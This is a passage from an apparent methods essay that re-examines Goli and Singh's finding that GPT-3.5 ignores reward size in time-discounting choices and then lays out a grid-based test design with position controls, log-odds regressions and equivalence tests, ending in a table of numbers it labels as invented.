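At a fixed delay, a higher interest rate always makes the later reward larger, but how much larger depends heavily on the delay. In Goli and Singh's design, raising the annual interest rate from 5% to 200% increases the later reward from 1,004 to 1,095 tokens when the delay is one month, and from 1,157 to 27,000 tokens when it is thirty-six months.

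For a chooser with a discount rate of 200% and μ = 1, the share of later choices rises from 48% to 50% over the one-month range and from 4% to 50% over the thirty-six-month range, even though the chooser is equally sensitive to amounts in both cases. A flat response to interest rates at short delays may therefore only mean that the amounts hardly changed.

Comparing different delays at a fixed interest rate is even less informative, because the amount and the delay rise together. A chooser whose discount rate equals the offered rate is indifferent at every delay and picks each option half the time. These answers look random, although the chooser responds to both the amount and the delay.

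Apparent patience can also be partly a response to the amount of money. Read and colleagues compare 100 dollars now with 110 in one year or 133 in three, both a return of 10% a year. The delay triples, but the extra money more than triples, from 10 dollars to 33. Someone who weighs the extra dollars against the years of waiting may therefore accept the longer delay and refuse the shorter one, and so seem more patient over long periods.

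Pooling trials with different delays can also make a model that decides by date first seem to prefer smaller rewards. Suppose such a model chooses the later reward 30% of the time when the delay is one month and 10% of the time when it is thirty-six months, regardless of the amount. Across the seven interest rates in Goli and Singh's design, the later reward averages 1,038 tokens at the short delay and 6,882 at the long one, so the model chooses the later reward less often when it is larger. In their GPT-3.5 data, a slight negative relation like this disappeared when they compared only trials with the same language and delay.

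### How much a refusal proves

Hess and colleagues describe what surveys can learn from someone who always takes the fastest trip. Each choice shows that the person values an hour at no less than some sum, but no choice sets an upper limit. Always taking the sooner reward is just as one-sided. If an exponential discounter prefers *r*₁ to a larger *r*₂ that arrives *d* months later, then

$$\delta > \left(\frac{r_2}{r_1}\right)^{12/d}-1.$$

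A refusal here means choosing the sooner reward in most repetitions, since a noisy chooser sometimes turns down an offer it values more.

If a model takes 1,000 tokens in one month over 27,000 in thirty-seven months, its discount rate must be above 200% a year, because growing 27-fold in three years means tripling every year. That is far above the corrected human average of 33%, but it is still a possible rate of impatience.

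If the 27,000 tokens arrive in month thirteen instead, refusing them implies a yearly growth factor above 27. If they arrive in month seven, the implied factor is above 729 (27²), and if they arrive in month two, it is above about 1.5 × 10¹⁷ (27¹²). A chooser who refuses them in month two marks down a reward by more than 96% for one extra month of waiting, while a discount rate of 33% a year takes off about 2%.

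Hyperbolic discounting cannot explain the last refusal at any value of *k*. With time in months, the 27,000 tokens lose value relative to the sooner reward by a factor of

$$\frac{1+2k}{1+k},$$

which is always below 2. They therefore remain worth more than 13 times as much as the 1,000. To refuse them, a hyperbolic chooser would have to regard 27,000 tokens as less than twice as good as 1,000, which is already a very weak response to amounts. For the offer in month thirty-seven, a *k* above 2.6 per month is enough.

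Present bias does not explain these choices either, because neither reward is immediate. Even if one were, the effect that Cheung and colleagues estimated for money would be far too small.

A finding that a model ignores amounts applies only to the range tested, which should include very large rewards after short delays. The short delay makes impatience an implausible explanation, and the large reward makes even a weak response to amounts easier to detect. Hess and colleagues warn that excessive incentives make a survey less realistic, but a shorter delay can replace some of the increase in the amount. For example, refusing to wait one extra day for 2,000 tokens instead of 1,000 implies a yearly growth factor of more than 2³⁶⁵, or about 7.5 × 10¹⁰⁹, even though 2,000 tokens should arouse little suspicion.

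## The GPT-3.5 experiment and what it shows

The claim that GPT-3.5 ignores the size of rewards is based on 246,400 answers that Goli and Singh collected from the March 1, 2023 version of the model, which OpenAI has since replaced. In 138,600 of these answers, the model chose between a smaller, sooner reward and a larger, later one. In the other 107,800, both rewards had the same date.

The version of the study that Goli and Singh posted in 2023 was mainly about whether the model's patience depends on the language of the prompt. In the version published in *Marketing Science*, *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Preferences?* (2024), they added GPT-4 and put more weight on the comparison with people.

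### The questions and the edited reply

Goli and Singh began each conversation by instructing GPT-3.5 to act as a survey participant paid in tokens and to answer "(1)" or "(2)" without explaining. Because GPT-3.5 sometimes replied that an AI model has no preferences, they replaced its reply with one they had written, in which it agreed to choose one of the two options. The model's only record of a conversation is the transcript sent with each request, so it continued as if it had written the reply itself. The results therefore describe GPT-3.5's choices after it has agreed to choose, and leave out any reluctance to answer.

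The sooner option was always 1,000 tokens in one month. The later option came 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 12, 18, 24 or 36 months after that, at an implied interest rate of 5%, 10%, 25%, 50%, 75%, 100% or 200% a year, which made 63 different offers. Goli and Singh gave GPT-3.5 each offer 100 times in each of 22 languages, using a separate instance of GPT to translate the prompts from English. GPT-4 answered each question ten times per language, for a total of 13,860 answers.

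GPT-3.5 tends to favour the first option in a list, so the sooner reward was option (1) in half of the trials and option (2) in the other half. Because the reward's number and position changed together, the design balances a preference for either.

### What GPT-3.5 chose

GPT-3.5 chose the later reward in 22% of trials. It did so two to three times as often when the delay was six months or less as when it was a year or more. Given the overall average, this implies roughly 30% for the short delays and 12% for the long ones.

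This drop is compatible with ordinary impatience. In the 2023 version, Goli and Singh treated it as evidence against discounting, because they expected an exponential or hyperbolic discounter to choose the later reward equally often at every delay. That is true of an exponential discounter without noise, but when choices are noisy, the log-odds formula predicts a drop whenever the discount rate is higher than the interest rate. For example, a chooser with a discount rate of 200% and μ = 1 accepts a return of 100% a year in 49% of trials when the delay is one month, and in 23% when it is thirty-six months.

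The effect of the interest rate is harder to reconcile with it. Averaged over languages and delays, the share of later choices stayed roughly level as the rate rose from 5% to 200%. For the chooser in the last example, that share would have risen from 30% to 50% on the same offers.

Goli and Singh then fitted a straight line to the chance of choosing the later reward as the gap between the rewards grew. Across all trials, that chance fell by 0.9 percentage points for each extra 1,000 tokens in the gap, a slope of −0.009. When they gave each combination of language and delay its own baseline (fixed effects), the slope became 0.001. Its standard error, a measure of statistical uncertainty, was also 0.001, so the slope is indistinguishable from zero.

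The slope is negative because the analysis pools all the delays, and the largest rewards have the longest delays. A model that took the later reward 30% of the time at delays of up to six months and 12% of the time at longer delays, regardless of the amount, would also have a slope of about −0.009 on these 63 offers. Using a separate baseline for each language does not remove this effect, because every language had the same offers, but using a separate baseline for each delay does.

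In the same-date control, GPT-3.5 chose between 1,000 tokens and a larger amount, from 1,041 to 7,376, both due on the same date two to twenty-five months later. It picked the larger amount 74% of the time. The slope was 0.012 per 1,000 tokens, with a standard error of 0.002. Goli and Singh concluded that the model could compare amounts but stopped using them when the dates differed.

### GPT-4, with and without reasoning

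GPT-4 took the later reward in 16% of trials, less often than GPT-3.5, but Goli and Singh found no lexicographic preference in it because its choices changed with the returns offered. The average share of later choices is therefore weak evidence of whether a model ignores amounts.

They could therefore estimate a discount rate for GPT-4, and it was considerably higher than the rates found in people. A chooser without noise, which takes the later reward whenever the interest rate is higher than its discount rate, gives a rough sense of scale. If its discount rate is between 100% and 200%, it takes the later reward at one of the seven interest rates in the design, or 14% of them. That share rises to 29% for a discount rate between 75% and 100%, and to 43% for one between 50% and 75%. Noise would change these figures, so they can't replace a fitted estimate.

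When GPT-4 had to explain its reasoning before choosing, it chose the later reward more often, 34.5% of the time. Goli and Singh call this procedure chain-of-thought conjoint, after conjoint analysis, a market research method for inferring what people value from their choices. The procedure brought GPT-4's choices closer to people's, though a gap remained.

In its explanations, GPT-4 also wrote less about other uses for the money and more about urgent needs as the interest rate rose. This seems backwards, since a higher return is a reason to wait. It may be that turning down a high return requires a stronger justification.

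Goli and Singh did not try the same procedure on GPT-3.5. Its disregard for amounts may have depended on having to answer at once. Answering at once does not produce the pattern by itself, since GPT-4 also did so in the standard condition. But GPT-3.5 was a weaker model and may have needed the extra steps to compare a gain with a delay.

### Differences between languages

GPT-3.5 chose the later reward least often in Russian (6.6%) and most often in Malay (37.2%). Goli and Singh tested whether grammar could explain such differences. English usually marks the future with words such as "will", while German speakers can say the equivalent of "I go to the cinema tomorrow". The economist Keith Chen had found that speakers of languages like German save more and plan further ahead. GPT-3.5 chose the later reward 2.8 percentage points less often in the 12 languages that require a future marker than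 in the 10 that do not. GPT-4 showed a difference in the same direction.

The standard error for GPT-3.5 is 0.7 points, but this understates the uncertainty about the effect of grammar. The calculation treats the 63 offers in each language as separate evidence, although grammar varies only between languages. Judging by how much variation the language baselines explain, a typical language lies about eight points above or below the average. Splitting 22 such languages at random into groups of 10 and 12 would often produce a gap of three or four points. The evidence for an effect of grammar is therefore weak.

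### Where the flat slope comes from

The slope of 0.001 summarises nine delays, but the longer delays count for much more. A regression with a baseline for each delay weights each delay in proportion to the squared spread of its amounts, and in this design that spread grows greatly with the delay.

| Delay | Later reward at 5% interest | Later reward at 200% interest | Weight in the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
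| 1 month | 1,004 | 1,095 | under 0.01% |
| 6 months | 1,024 | 1,732 | 0.07% |
| 12 months | 1,050 | 3,000 | 0.5% |
| 18 months | 1,075 | 5,196 | 2% |
| 24 months | 1,102 | 9,000 | 8% |
| 36 months | 1,157 | 27,000 | 89% |

The five delays under a year have a combined weight of 0.1%. The offer of 27,000 tokens accounts for about 70% of the total, so the slope mostly reflects whether GPT-3.5 took that offer more often than the other offers at the same delay.

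The plot against interest rates does give each delay equal weight. But at a one-month delay, the later reward never exceeds 1,095 tokens, so a flat response there is only weak evidence that GPT-3.5 ignores the size of rewards. Neither analysis shows what GPT-3.5 would have chosen if offered a much larger reward after a short delay.

At thirty-six months, GPT-3.5 clearly responded much less to the size of the reward than a chooser with the typical human discount rate of 33% and μ = 1 would. As the reward rises from 1,157 to 27,000 tokens, that chooser's share of later choices would go from 33% to 92%. For GPT-3.5, the estimated slope plus or minus two standard errors implies a change of between about −3 and +8 percentage points.

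The model could still have had a smaller response to reward size. Suppose the share of later choices at this delay was 10% for the smallest reward, rose gradually to 14% at 5,359 tokens and stayed there for the two largest. The model would be 40% more likely to wait for the largest rewards than for the smallest, but the fitted slope would be about 0.001, the same as the published one. A straight line is a poor way to detect a response that levels off, particularly when one extreme amount has most of the weight in the fit.

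Steep discounting would also make choices look almost unaffected by reward size in this experiment. At a discount rate of 1,000% a year, 27,000 tokens three years later are worth about 20 tokens at the sooner date. With μ = 1, a chooser with this rate would choose them in 2% of trials, compared with 0.1% for the smallest reward. Adding some random answers would raise both shares without making the difference easier to see.

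### Whether it is larger, and by how much

The same-date control was meant to show that GPT-3.5 responds to amounts when the dates match, and the fitted line shows that it does. The line puts the chance of choosing the larger reward at 71% when that reward is 1,041 tokens and 79% when it is 7,376. With an advantage of just 41 tokens, the chance is already 21 points above an even split, and another 6,335 tokens add only eight points. GPT-3.5 seems to have responded mainly to which number was larger, and only slightly to how much larger it was.

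This weakens the comparison with the main experiment, where the later reward was always the larger one. If being larger added a fixed amount to a reward's appeal, the effect would be the same in every trial and would not show up in the slope. A model could choose based on both which reward is larger and which is sooner, usually pick the sooner one, and still produce a flat line. That model would not be lexicographic, because it would pick the later reward even less often if that reward were no larger than the sooner one. Goli and Singh did not include such offers.

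The amounts in the two experiments also differ. The largest reward in the control is 7,376 tokens, so the control did not include the 27,000-token offer that dominates the main slope. If GPT-3.5 doubted that anyone would pay such a sum, the control could not have detected it. The smallest gap in the control is 41 tokens, and 12 of the 63 offers in the main experiment have smaller gaps.

A difference in the range of amounts can also create a difference in slope. Suppose the same-date share rises by 0.012 per 1,000 tokens up to 7,376 and then levels off. The same response would have a slope of about 0.0035 over the amounts in the main experiment. The slope would be even lower in trials where the model rarely waits, because a given change in log-odds moves a share of 12% by fewer points than a share of 74%. This lowers the expected slope to about 0.002, which is well within the uncertainty around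 the published 0.001. The difference between 0.012 and 0.001 is therefore not enough to conclude that GPT-3.5 was less sensitive to amounts when the dates differed.

### Random answers and the order of the options

A model that can compare two numbers should almost always choose 7,376 tokens over 1,000 when both arrive on the same date. GPT-3.5 got about one in four of these choices wrong, so many of its answers in both experiments may have been random.

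GPT-3.5 chose the larger reward 74% of the time when both rewards had the same date. If it answered some of these questions at random and the rest correctly, 52% of its answers would have to be random, since half of those would also go to the larger reward. In the main experiment, at most 44% of the answers can be random, because half of any random answers would go to the later reward and the model chose it only 22% of the time. The limit is about 24% at delays of a year or more, and 13% in Russian. A single rate of random answering therefore cannot explain both averages, and GPT-3.5's preference for the sooner reward is real.

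A constant position bias could explain both. Suppose the bias adds 2 to the log-odds of choosing whichever option is listed first. The model might then choose the larger same-date reward 98% of the time when it is listed first and 50% when it is second, an average of 74%. In the main experiment, it might choose the later reward 43% of the time when it is first and 1% when it is second, an average of 22%. Without the bias, the model in this example would strongly prefer the larger amount and the earlier date, choosing them about 88% and 91% of the time.

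The 26% of wrong answers may have come from confusion about the amounts or from a habit of answering "(1)". Goli and Singh balanced the order of the options but published only averages over both orders, so the cause remains an open question. *Fragile Preferences* (2025) reports that order effects can lead language models to choose strictly inferior options, so errors from such a habit would not be unusual. If the habit caused the wrong answers, the model would be better at comparing amounts than the control suggests.

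### What the averages can hide

The regression gives each language its own baseline, so it allows for GPT-3.5 being more patient in Malay than in Russian. But it fits a single slope for reward size to all 22 languages, which could hide differences in how the model responds to amounts. If, at thirty-six months, going from the smallest reward to the largest raised the share of later choices by 10 points in half of the languages and lowered it by 5 in the rest, the average would be a rise of 2.5 points, almost exactly what a slope of 0.001 implies. A fall is conceivable because a very large promise might look less credible.

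The same-date results also differ between languages. Language baselines explain almost 9% of the variation in those answers, so a typical language was about 13 percentage points above or below the average of 74%. In some languages, GPT-3.5 may have been barely better than chance at picking the larger amount. If its choices in those languages didn't change with the size of the rewards in the main experiment, that would not be evidence about its priorities. A fair test of lexicographic choice needs the same-date and main results from the same language.

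One of Goli and Singh's own regressions suggests that the interest rate did affect the answers. In their analysis of grammar, they first gave each delay its own baseline, then gave one to each combination of delay and interest rate. The adjusted R², the share of variation explained after a penalty for extra terms, rose from 0.050 to 0.059. If the interest rate made no difference at a given delay, the adjusted R² would barely have changed. The increase means that the share of later choices for a typical offer was about four percentage points above or below the average for its delay. Each share comes from 2,200 answers, so sampling error alone would produce deviations of about one point.

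Four points is less than the difference between short and long delays, but too large for the choices to be statistically independent of the amounts. The direction of the effect can't be read from the regression. Since the plot against interest rates is roughly level, the deviations must largely cancel when averaged over delays. They may be due to how particular numbers look, such as a round 2,000 compared with 1,953, rather than to their size. Differences in translation between conditions could also have contributed, although much of that effect would average out over 22 languages. Whatever the cause, GPT-3.5's answers probably do not fit the strict definition, even if larger rewards had no consistent advantage.

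### A different experiment on GPT-3.5

In *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT* (2023), Chen, Liu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 divide 100 points between a reward today and a reward one month later. The exchange rate varied over 25 rounds, and they ran the whole series 100 times. They then measured how consistent the choices were with maximising some well-behaved utility function. GPT-3.5 scored higher than American participants on the same tasks.

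Consistency does not rule out a time-first rule, since a chooser that put all 100 points into today's reward in every round would get a perfect score. But Chen and colleagues also estimated preferences from the choices and found only minor differences between GPT-3.5 and people. A model that always put everything into today's reward would probably have stood out.

The delay in this experiment was one month, a delay for which Goli and Singh have the least evidence. The experiment also differed from theirs in making the sooner reward immediate, setting the temperature to zero, and letting the model choose any split of the points. The model's choices became significantly less consistent when Chen and colleagues offered eleven options instead. They also became less consistent when the same prices were stated as points per unit of reward instead of units of reward per point. GPT-3.5 may have been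 able to trade time against money in one format but not in another, in which case the lexicographic pattern would be due to the two-option question as much as to the model.

### How much of the claim survives

When GPT-3.5 had to answer at once, it favoured the sooner of two rewards by a wide margin, which grew at delays of a year or more. At a delay of three years, even a reward 27 times as large did not make it much more willing to wait. Neither random answering nor a human-like discount rate with moderate noise can explain this. However, a very high discount rate could, as could a response to reward size that levels off early, so the data do not establish a lexicographic preference.

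The abstract of the journal version still attributes a lexicographic preference to GPT-3.5. The expanded manuscript moved the supporting analysis to an online appendix, where the slopes and the same-date results are unchanged from 2023. The appendix does not break these results down by delay, language or option order.

Goli and Singh have provided replication files through the journal. If these contain the individual answers, other researchers could settle several of the open points without new trials by fitting a separate slope for each language and delay, leaving out the 27,000-token offer, and comparing the two option orders. But the files cannot show how GPT-3.5 would have responded to 27,000 tokens after a one-month delay, because Goli and Singh never made that offer.

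## How to test a model for it

A test for time-first choice has to vary the amount and the delay independently, most simply with a grid. One offer stays fixed at 1,000 tokens in one month. The other is worth 800, 1,000, 1,050, 1,200, 2,000, 5,000 or 27,000 tokens, and arrives on the same date or a day, a week, a month, six months, a year or three years later. Combining every amount with every delay gives 49 pairs of offers. They include 27,000 tokens after a delay of one month, which GPT-3.5 was never tested on, and the same reward after one day.

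### The trials

In 30 of the 49 pairs the later offer is the larger one, as in an ordinary experiment. The others are controls.

| Type of trial | Pairs | Example | What a time-first chooser does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later offer larger | 30 | 1,000 in one month, or 27,000 a day later | Mostly takes the sooner offer, equally often at every amount |
| Same date | 6 | 1,000 or 27,000, both in one month | Mostly takes the larger offer |
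| Equal amounts | 6 | 1,000 in one month, or 1,000 a year later | Takes the sooner offer as often as when the later one is larger |
| Sooner offer larger | 6 | 1,000 in one month, or 800 a year later | The same again |
| Identical offers | 1 | 1,000 or 1,000, both in one month | Has no reason to prefer either |

The trials with equal or smaller later amounts, which the GPT-3.5 experiment lacked, show whether a model picks the later offer more often just because it is larger. If it does, the share of later choices drops when the amounts are equal, at 1,000 tokens, and again when the later amount is smaller, at 800. A time-first chooser picks the later offer equally often at all seven amounts. The 800-token trials also give a rough error rate for every other kind of chooser, since a model that weighs time against money has no reason to wait for less.

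The identical offers isolate position bias. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* reports that several models put almost all their probability on one label when both options were the same portfolio. After a correction for position, every model still favoured the portfolio with the higher return and lower risk.

The same-date trials are worth repeating with both rewards due in three years, in case a model compares amounts less well when the rewards are far in the future. The repeats add seven pairs, for a total of 56.

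### Order, labels and wording

Each pair needs four versions, to cover both orders of the offers and both ways of assigning the labels. The tester should report results for the two orders separately, because their average can hide a model that chooses only by position. Rios-Sialer and colleagues found such a case in a set of investment choices with deadlines of one to five years. When the deadline was two years, swapping the options changed the answer of a small Qwen model from Alibaba in every pair. The model chose the long-term investment about half the time, which could be mistaken for indecision.

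If a model leans towards one position without ignoring the offers, the two orders also allow a correction. Let ℓ₁ be the log-odds of choosing the later offer when it comes first, and ℓ₂ the log-odds when it comes second. If coming first adds a constant *b* to an offer's log-odds, the underlying preference *v* and the bias are

$$v=\frac{\ell_1+\ell_2}{2},\qquad b=\frac{\ell_1-\ell_2}{2}.$$

Averaging the log-odds works better than averaging the shares. In the earlier example of position bias, a true share of 40% became 93% in one order and 3% in the other. The log-odds of those two shares average about −0.4, which corresponds to a share of about 40%, while the shares themselves average 48%.

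The currency and the scenario can also affect the result. When Goli and Singh asked GPT-4 about dollars in English, its estimated discount rate was 119% a year. When they used tokens instead, the 95% confidence interval for the group of languages that includes English was 195% to 221%. Rios-Sialer and colleagues put the same investment choice into eight scenarios, and for some models the share of long-term choices changed by more than 20 percentage points.

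The tester should write several dozen wordings and use all of them with every pair. The wordings can differ in currency, number format ("2,000", "2000" or "two thousand") and date format ("in 31 days" or a calendar date). Multiplying both amounts by a factor such as 1.37 keeps their ratio and avoids round numbers, which the model may choose more often because they are round.

The tester should not tell the model how to decide. *Sparks of Rationality* told models to choose while "weighing the payoff of waiting against the time you must wait". This instruction might lead a model that would otherwise go by date alone to compare amounts. The tester also should not add a third option to make the question look more natural. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, adding an option that was clearly worse than the other two changed the odds between them, in some models by a lot.

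With 40 wordings, the 56 pairs in four versions come to 8,960 prompts.

### Reading the answers

If a model's weights are public, the tester can read the probability of each answer directly. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* does this by having open-weight models complete the phrase "I choose Option" and recording the scores of "A" and "B" after a single pass through the network. A label can correspond to more than one token, such as "A" with and without a space in front, so the tester has to add up the probabilities of all its tokens. Some probability may also fall on text that is not an answer, as about a quarter did for Meta's Llama 3.1 70B.

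Reading the model's choice probabilities directly can reveal effects of reward size that are too small to find by sampling. If a larger reward raises the chance of choosing the later option from 0.1% to 0.3%, the odds triple, but a tester who only counts answers would need nearly 8,000 at each amount to have a good chance of noticing.

Some companies disclose the probabilities of a model's first token. With other models, the tester has to ask the same question repeatedly, in a new conversation each time. The tester should set the temperature to 1 and switch off any setting that discards unlikely tokens, since such a setting can make a model that chooses the later reward 3% of the time appear never to choose it.

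If a model allows it, the tester should run the whole grid both with immediate answers and with written reasoning, and analyse the two runs separately. In the second run, the probability of the final answer depends on the reasoning before it, so the tester has to generate the reasoning many times rather than read the probability once. The answer can also contradict the reasoning. In one of Rios-Sialer and colleagues' trials, a Qwen model wrote that it would prefer 14 dollars today and then answered "LATER".

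### Slopes on amount

The analysis can start with a plot of the share of later choices against the amount, with one line for each delay. For a time-first chooser, every line is flat, though their heights may differ.

A regression can estimate each slope. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026) provide a template in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* They gave language models choices between a standard and a premium product. In one set of trials they raised only the premium product's price, and in another they changed only its description. They regressed the log-odds of each choice on the logarithm of the attribute they had varied, with a term for option order and an interaction term to test whether the context changed the slope.

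For dated rewards, the interaction can compare trials with equal and different dates:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{later})}{P(\text{sooner})}=\alpha_D+\beta\ln\frac{r_2}{r_1}+\theta\,S\ln\frac{r_2}{r_1}+\gamma\,O.$$

Each delay *D* has its own baseline α. *S* is 1 if the dates are the same and 0 otherwise, and *O* is 1 if the later offer is presented first and −1 if it is presented second. In same-date trials, "later" means the offer whose amount varies. The slope on amount is β when the dates differ and β + θ when they are the same.

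If a model discounts and its choices are equally noisy in both kinds of trial, β is positive and θ is zero. If it chooses by time first, β is zero and θ is positive. A positive θ alone doesn't show time-first choice, because a model that still takes account of amounts may compare them less reliably when it also has to consider dates, which makes both coefficients positive. Estimating a separate β for each delay also helps to detect a model with a cut-off, which responds to amounts at short delays but not at long ones.

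The average share of later choices is not a substitute for these slopes. Sun and colleagues found that framing a purchase as a pleasure rather than a practical task made the average model more than twice as likely to choose the premium product. People shopping for pleasure are thought to care less about price and more about quality, but the models' sensitivities to price and quality both shifted that way in only 26% of the combinations of model and frame.

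### The choice surface

*Sparks of Rationality* presents choices as a surface over two dimensions, the delay and the premium, which is the percentage by which the later reward exceeds the sooner one. A simple version is

$$P(\text{later})=\sigma(b_0+b_d\cdot\text{delay}+b_p\cdot\text{premium}),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The function σ turns log-odds into a probability. On a map with delay along the bottom and premium up the side, the model is indifferent wherever the expression in brackets is zero, which happens along the line

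$$\text{premium}=-\frac{b_0+b_d\cdot\text{delay}}{b_p}.$$

Suppose that *b*₀ is −0.5, *b*_d is −0.1 per month and *b*_p is 0.02 per percentage point. The premium needed for the model to choose the later reward is then 25% plus 5 percentage points for each month of delay, or 85% for a year. If *b*_p were 0.0002 instead, the premium for a year would be 8,500%. As *b*_p approaches zero, the line becomes steeper and moves off the map.

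| *b*_d | *b*_p | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly negative | Clearly positive | Weighs delay against amount |
| Clearly negative | Near zero | Time-first choice, if the sooner reward has the majority |
| Near zero | Clearly positive | Goes by amount, or is very patient |
| Near zero | Near zero | Position bias or random answers if *b*₀ is also near zero |

The last row has an exception. A model that takes the sooner reward 95% of the time at every delay has a *b*_d of zero and a clearly negative *b*₀, but it still fits the definition of time-first choice, which does not require the share of sooner choices to depend on the length of the delay.

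The premiums on the grid run from −20% to 2,600%, so a linear term in the premium would depend mostly on the largest reward. Using ln(*r*₂/*r*₁) instead spreads the amounts more evenly. The range of premiums also matters, because a model that chooses the later reward only at premiums of 200% or more would appear to ignore amounts in *Sparks of Rationality*, where the premiums stop at 143%.

If a model never takes the later reward, the regression has no finite solution, and the tester can only report an upper limit on the share of answers that choose it. For example, if the model never takes the later reward in 1,280 answers, the true share is probably below 0.25%.

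### Predicting held-out trials

Another way to compare explanations is to fit each of them to part of the data and see how well it predicts the rest. Abels and colleagues did this for models playing economic games, where they compared a full account of preferences and errors with simpler versions of it. Four candidates are enough here:

- **Discounting:** a discount rate δ and a noise parameter μ.
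- **Time-first:** a fixed share of later choices for each delay, and a response to amounts only when the dates match.
- **Position:** a fixed chance of choosing whichever offer comes first.
- **Random:** each offer half the time.

The discounting and time-first accounts should both include a position term and a lapse rate, so that neither is rejected merely because the language model sometimes favors an option for its position or answers at random.

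The tester should hold out whole amounts and whole wordings, because holding out individual answers would leave other answers to the same prompt in the data used for fitting. The 27,000-token trials are particularly useful because a discounting chooser with any real sensitivity to amounts has to take the later reward more often there, while a time-first chooser behaves as it does at 1,050 tokens. A standard score is the average logarithm of the probability that each candidate assigned to the actual answers. Giving both options equal probability scores −0.69, and better predictions score closer to zero.

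### Showing that an effect is negligible

A slope that is not statistically significant may still be real. *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results* (2026) describes such a result as only an absence of evidence for a difference. Suppose a model takes the later reward 22% of the time at a small amount and 30% at a large one. With 100 answers at each amount, a difference has to exceed about 11 or 12 points to be significant, so an ordinary test would miss this 8-point difference about three times out of four.

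Equivalence testing presumes that a meaningful effect exists until the data reject it. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) recommends that researchers first decide on the smallest effect that would matter in either direction, which sets an upper and a lower bound. They then run two one-sided tests, one to reject effects above the upper bound and one to reject effects below the lower bound. If both tests reject, researchers conclude that any remaining effect is too small to matter. *A practical test of the link between perceived identifiability and prosociality* explains that running each test at the 5% level is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval lies between the bounds.

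The result depends on the bounds, so a tester who chose them after seeing the data could get whichever answer they preferred. *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment* (2026) applies the method to two non-significant results, with bounds of 0.20 standard deviations either way. An estimate of 0.015 passed, but an estimate of −0.102 failed because its interval extended just past the lower bound. With bounds of 0.10, both would have failed.

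For a model that takes the later reward 22% of the time, as GPT-3.5 did, a reasonable goal might be to show that raising the amount changes this share by less than 5 points. If the true change is zero, the number of answers needed at each of the two amounts is

$$n=\frac{2\,p(1-p)\,(1.645+1.282)^2}{\Delta^2}=\frac{2\times0.22\times0.78\times8.57}{0.05^2}\approx1{,}180.$$

Here *p* is the base rate and Δ is the bound. The 1.645 comes from testing at the 5% level. The 1.282 allows each of the two tests a 10% chance of failing, which leaves an 80% chance that both succeed. With 1,180 answers per amount, the 90% interval extends 2.8 points either side of the estimate, so the observed change must be smaller than 2.2 points for the test to succeed. With fewer than about 370 answers per amount, the test cannot succeed even if the two shares are identical. Tightening the bound to 2 points raises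 the requirement to about 7,350 answers per amount.

On the grid, a change of less than 5 points in the share of choices to wait between 1,050 and 27,000 tokens would exclude any μ below about 12, so even a very noisy discounter would fail the test. But a 5-point bound is too loose when the base rate is low. At 2%, for example, the odds of waiting could triple and the share would still rise by less than 4 points. For such a model, the tester should set the bound as an odds ratio.

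### Why the wording has to vary

The calculation assumes that the answers are independent. Asking one question 1,180 times measures precisely how the model responds to that question. For an open-weight model, a single pass would give the exact probability. Neither method measures how the model would respond if the tester wrote "dollars" instead of "tokens".

Suppose the effect of a larger reward varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 6 points. A test with one wording then has an uncertainty of about 6 points, however many times the tester repeats it. With 40 wordings, this part of the uncertainty shrinks to just under 1 point. This still lowers the chance of a successful equivalence test from 80% to about 64%, so the tester needs more wordings or more answers. The simplest way to account for the variation between wordings is to calculate the change in share for each one and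 treat the 40 changes as the data.

Repeating some questions is still useful for measuring noise. Abels and colleagues repeated 100 scenarios and used another 400 only once each. Eight answers to each of the grid's 8,960 prompts would give 1,280 answers per pair and 71,680 in total, about half as many as Goli and Singh collected in their main GPT-3.5 experiment.

### Shortcuts that miss the pattern

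Price lists are quicker, but they usually stop at a modest premium. In *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance*, the later reward is always 20 cents and the sooner one never drops below 13, so the premium never exceeds 54%. The model names the row, from 1 to 8, where it would first switch to the later reward, instead of making the eight choices one by one. A time-first chooser would never switch, but none of the allowed answers means "never". The scoring only allows discount factors between 0.62 and 0.95, so this chooser would probably score near the lower limit and look like an ordinary impatient one. Some models in the study named the same row every time, which could reflect a firm rule or just a habit of naming that number.

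A search for the indifference point has no such ceiling in principle. The tester raises the later amount if the model refuses it and lowers it if the model accepts, until the refused and accepted amounts converge. A model that always puts time first has no indifference point. Rios-Sialer and colleagues ran such searches on 27 questions from a standard questionnaire, raising the later reward to as much as 20 times the immediate one. They found an indifference point for 26 of the questions when a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters answered at once, but for only ten when it wrote out its reasoning first. In one of the failed searches, the model chose $31 today over $620 in a week and mentioned inflation as a concern.

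Averaging only the successful searches can reverse the conclusion. Rios-Sialer and colleagues measured impatience by *k* in the hyperbolic formula, with time in days. The average *k* was 0.076 without reasoning and 0.043 with it. The lower figure suggests that reasoning made the model more patient, but it leaves out 17 questions on which the model refused every offer. Turning down 620 dollars in a week for 31 today implies a *k* above 2.7. Testers should record such refusals as "more than 20 times" and report how many there were.

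A search can also find a tipping point that does not exist. If a time-first chooser takes the later reward in 10% of trials, whatever the amount, there is a 65% chance that it will do so at least once in a search of ten questions, and the search will then settle on a false tipping point. One of the tipping points that Rios-Sialer and colleagues report, for a Qwen model playing a heroin patient, lies between 924 and 925 dollars, near the search's upper limit of 940 dollars. The model gave nearly the same reasons for opposite answers. Repeating the question at both amounts would show whether the change was more than a stray answer.

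The most damaging shortcut is to exclude, after collecting the data, every model whose answers don't form a smooth discount curve, as a researcher who wants to compare curves may do. A model that chooses by date whenever the dates differ has no indifference points and therefore no curve, so it would be excluded. The remaining models would then all appear to discount, however common such models were in the original sample.

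### An invented example

The following numbers are invented to show how the steps fit together. They cover part of the grid, with 1,280 answers per pair from 40 wordings that made little difference. Each entry has two percentages, which show how often the model chose the offer whose amount varies when that offer came first and when it came second.

| Delay | 800 | 1,000 | 1,050 | 2,000 | 27,000 |
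|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 / 2 | 60 / 40 | 97 / 93 | 99 / 98 | 99 / 99 |
| One day | 37 / 22 | 38 / 21 | 38 / 22 | 37 / 23 | 39 / 22 |
| One month | 29 / 15 | 30 / 14 | 29 / 15 | 28 / 15 | 30 / 15 |
| One year | 14 / 7 | 13 / 7 | 14 / 6 | 14 / 7 | 14 / 7 |

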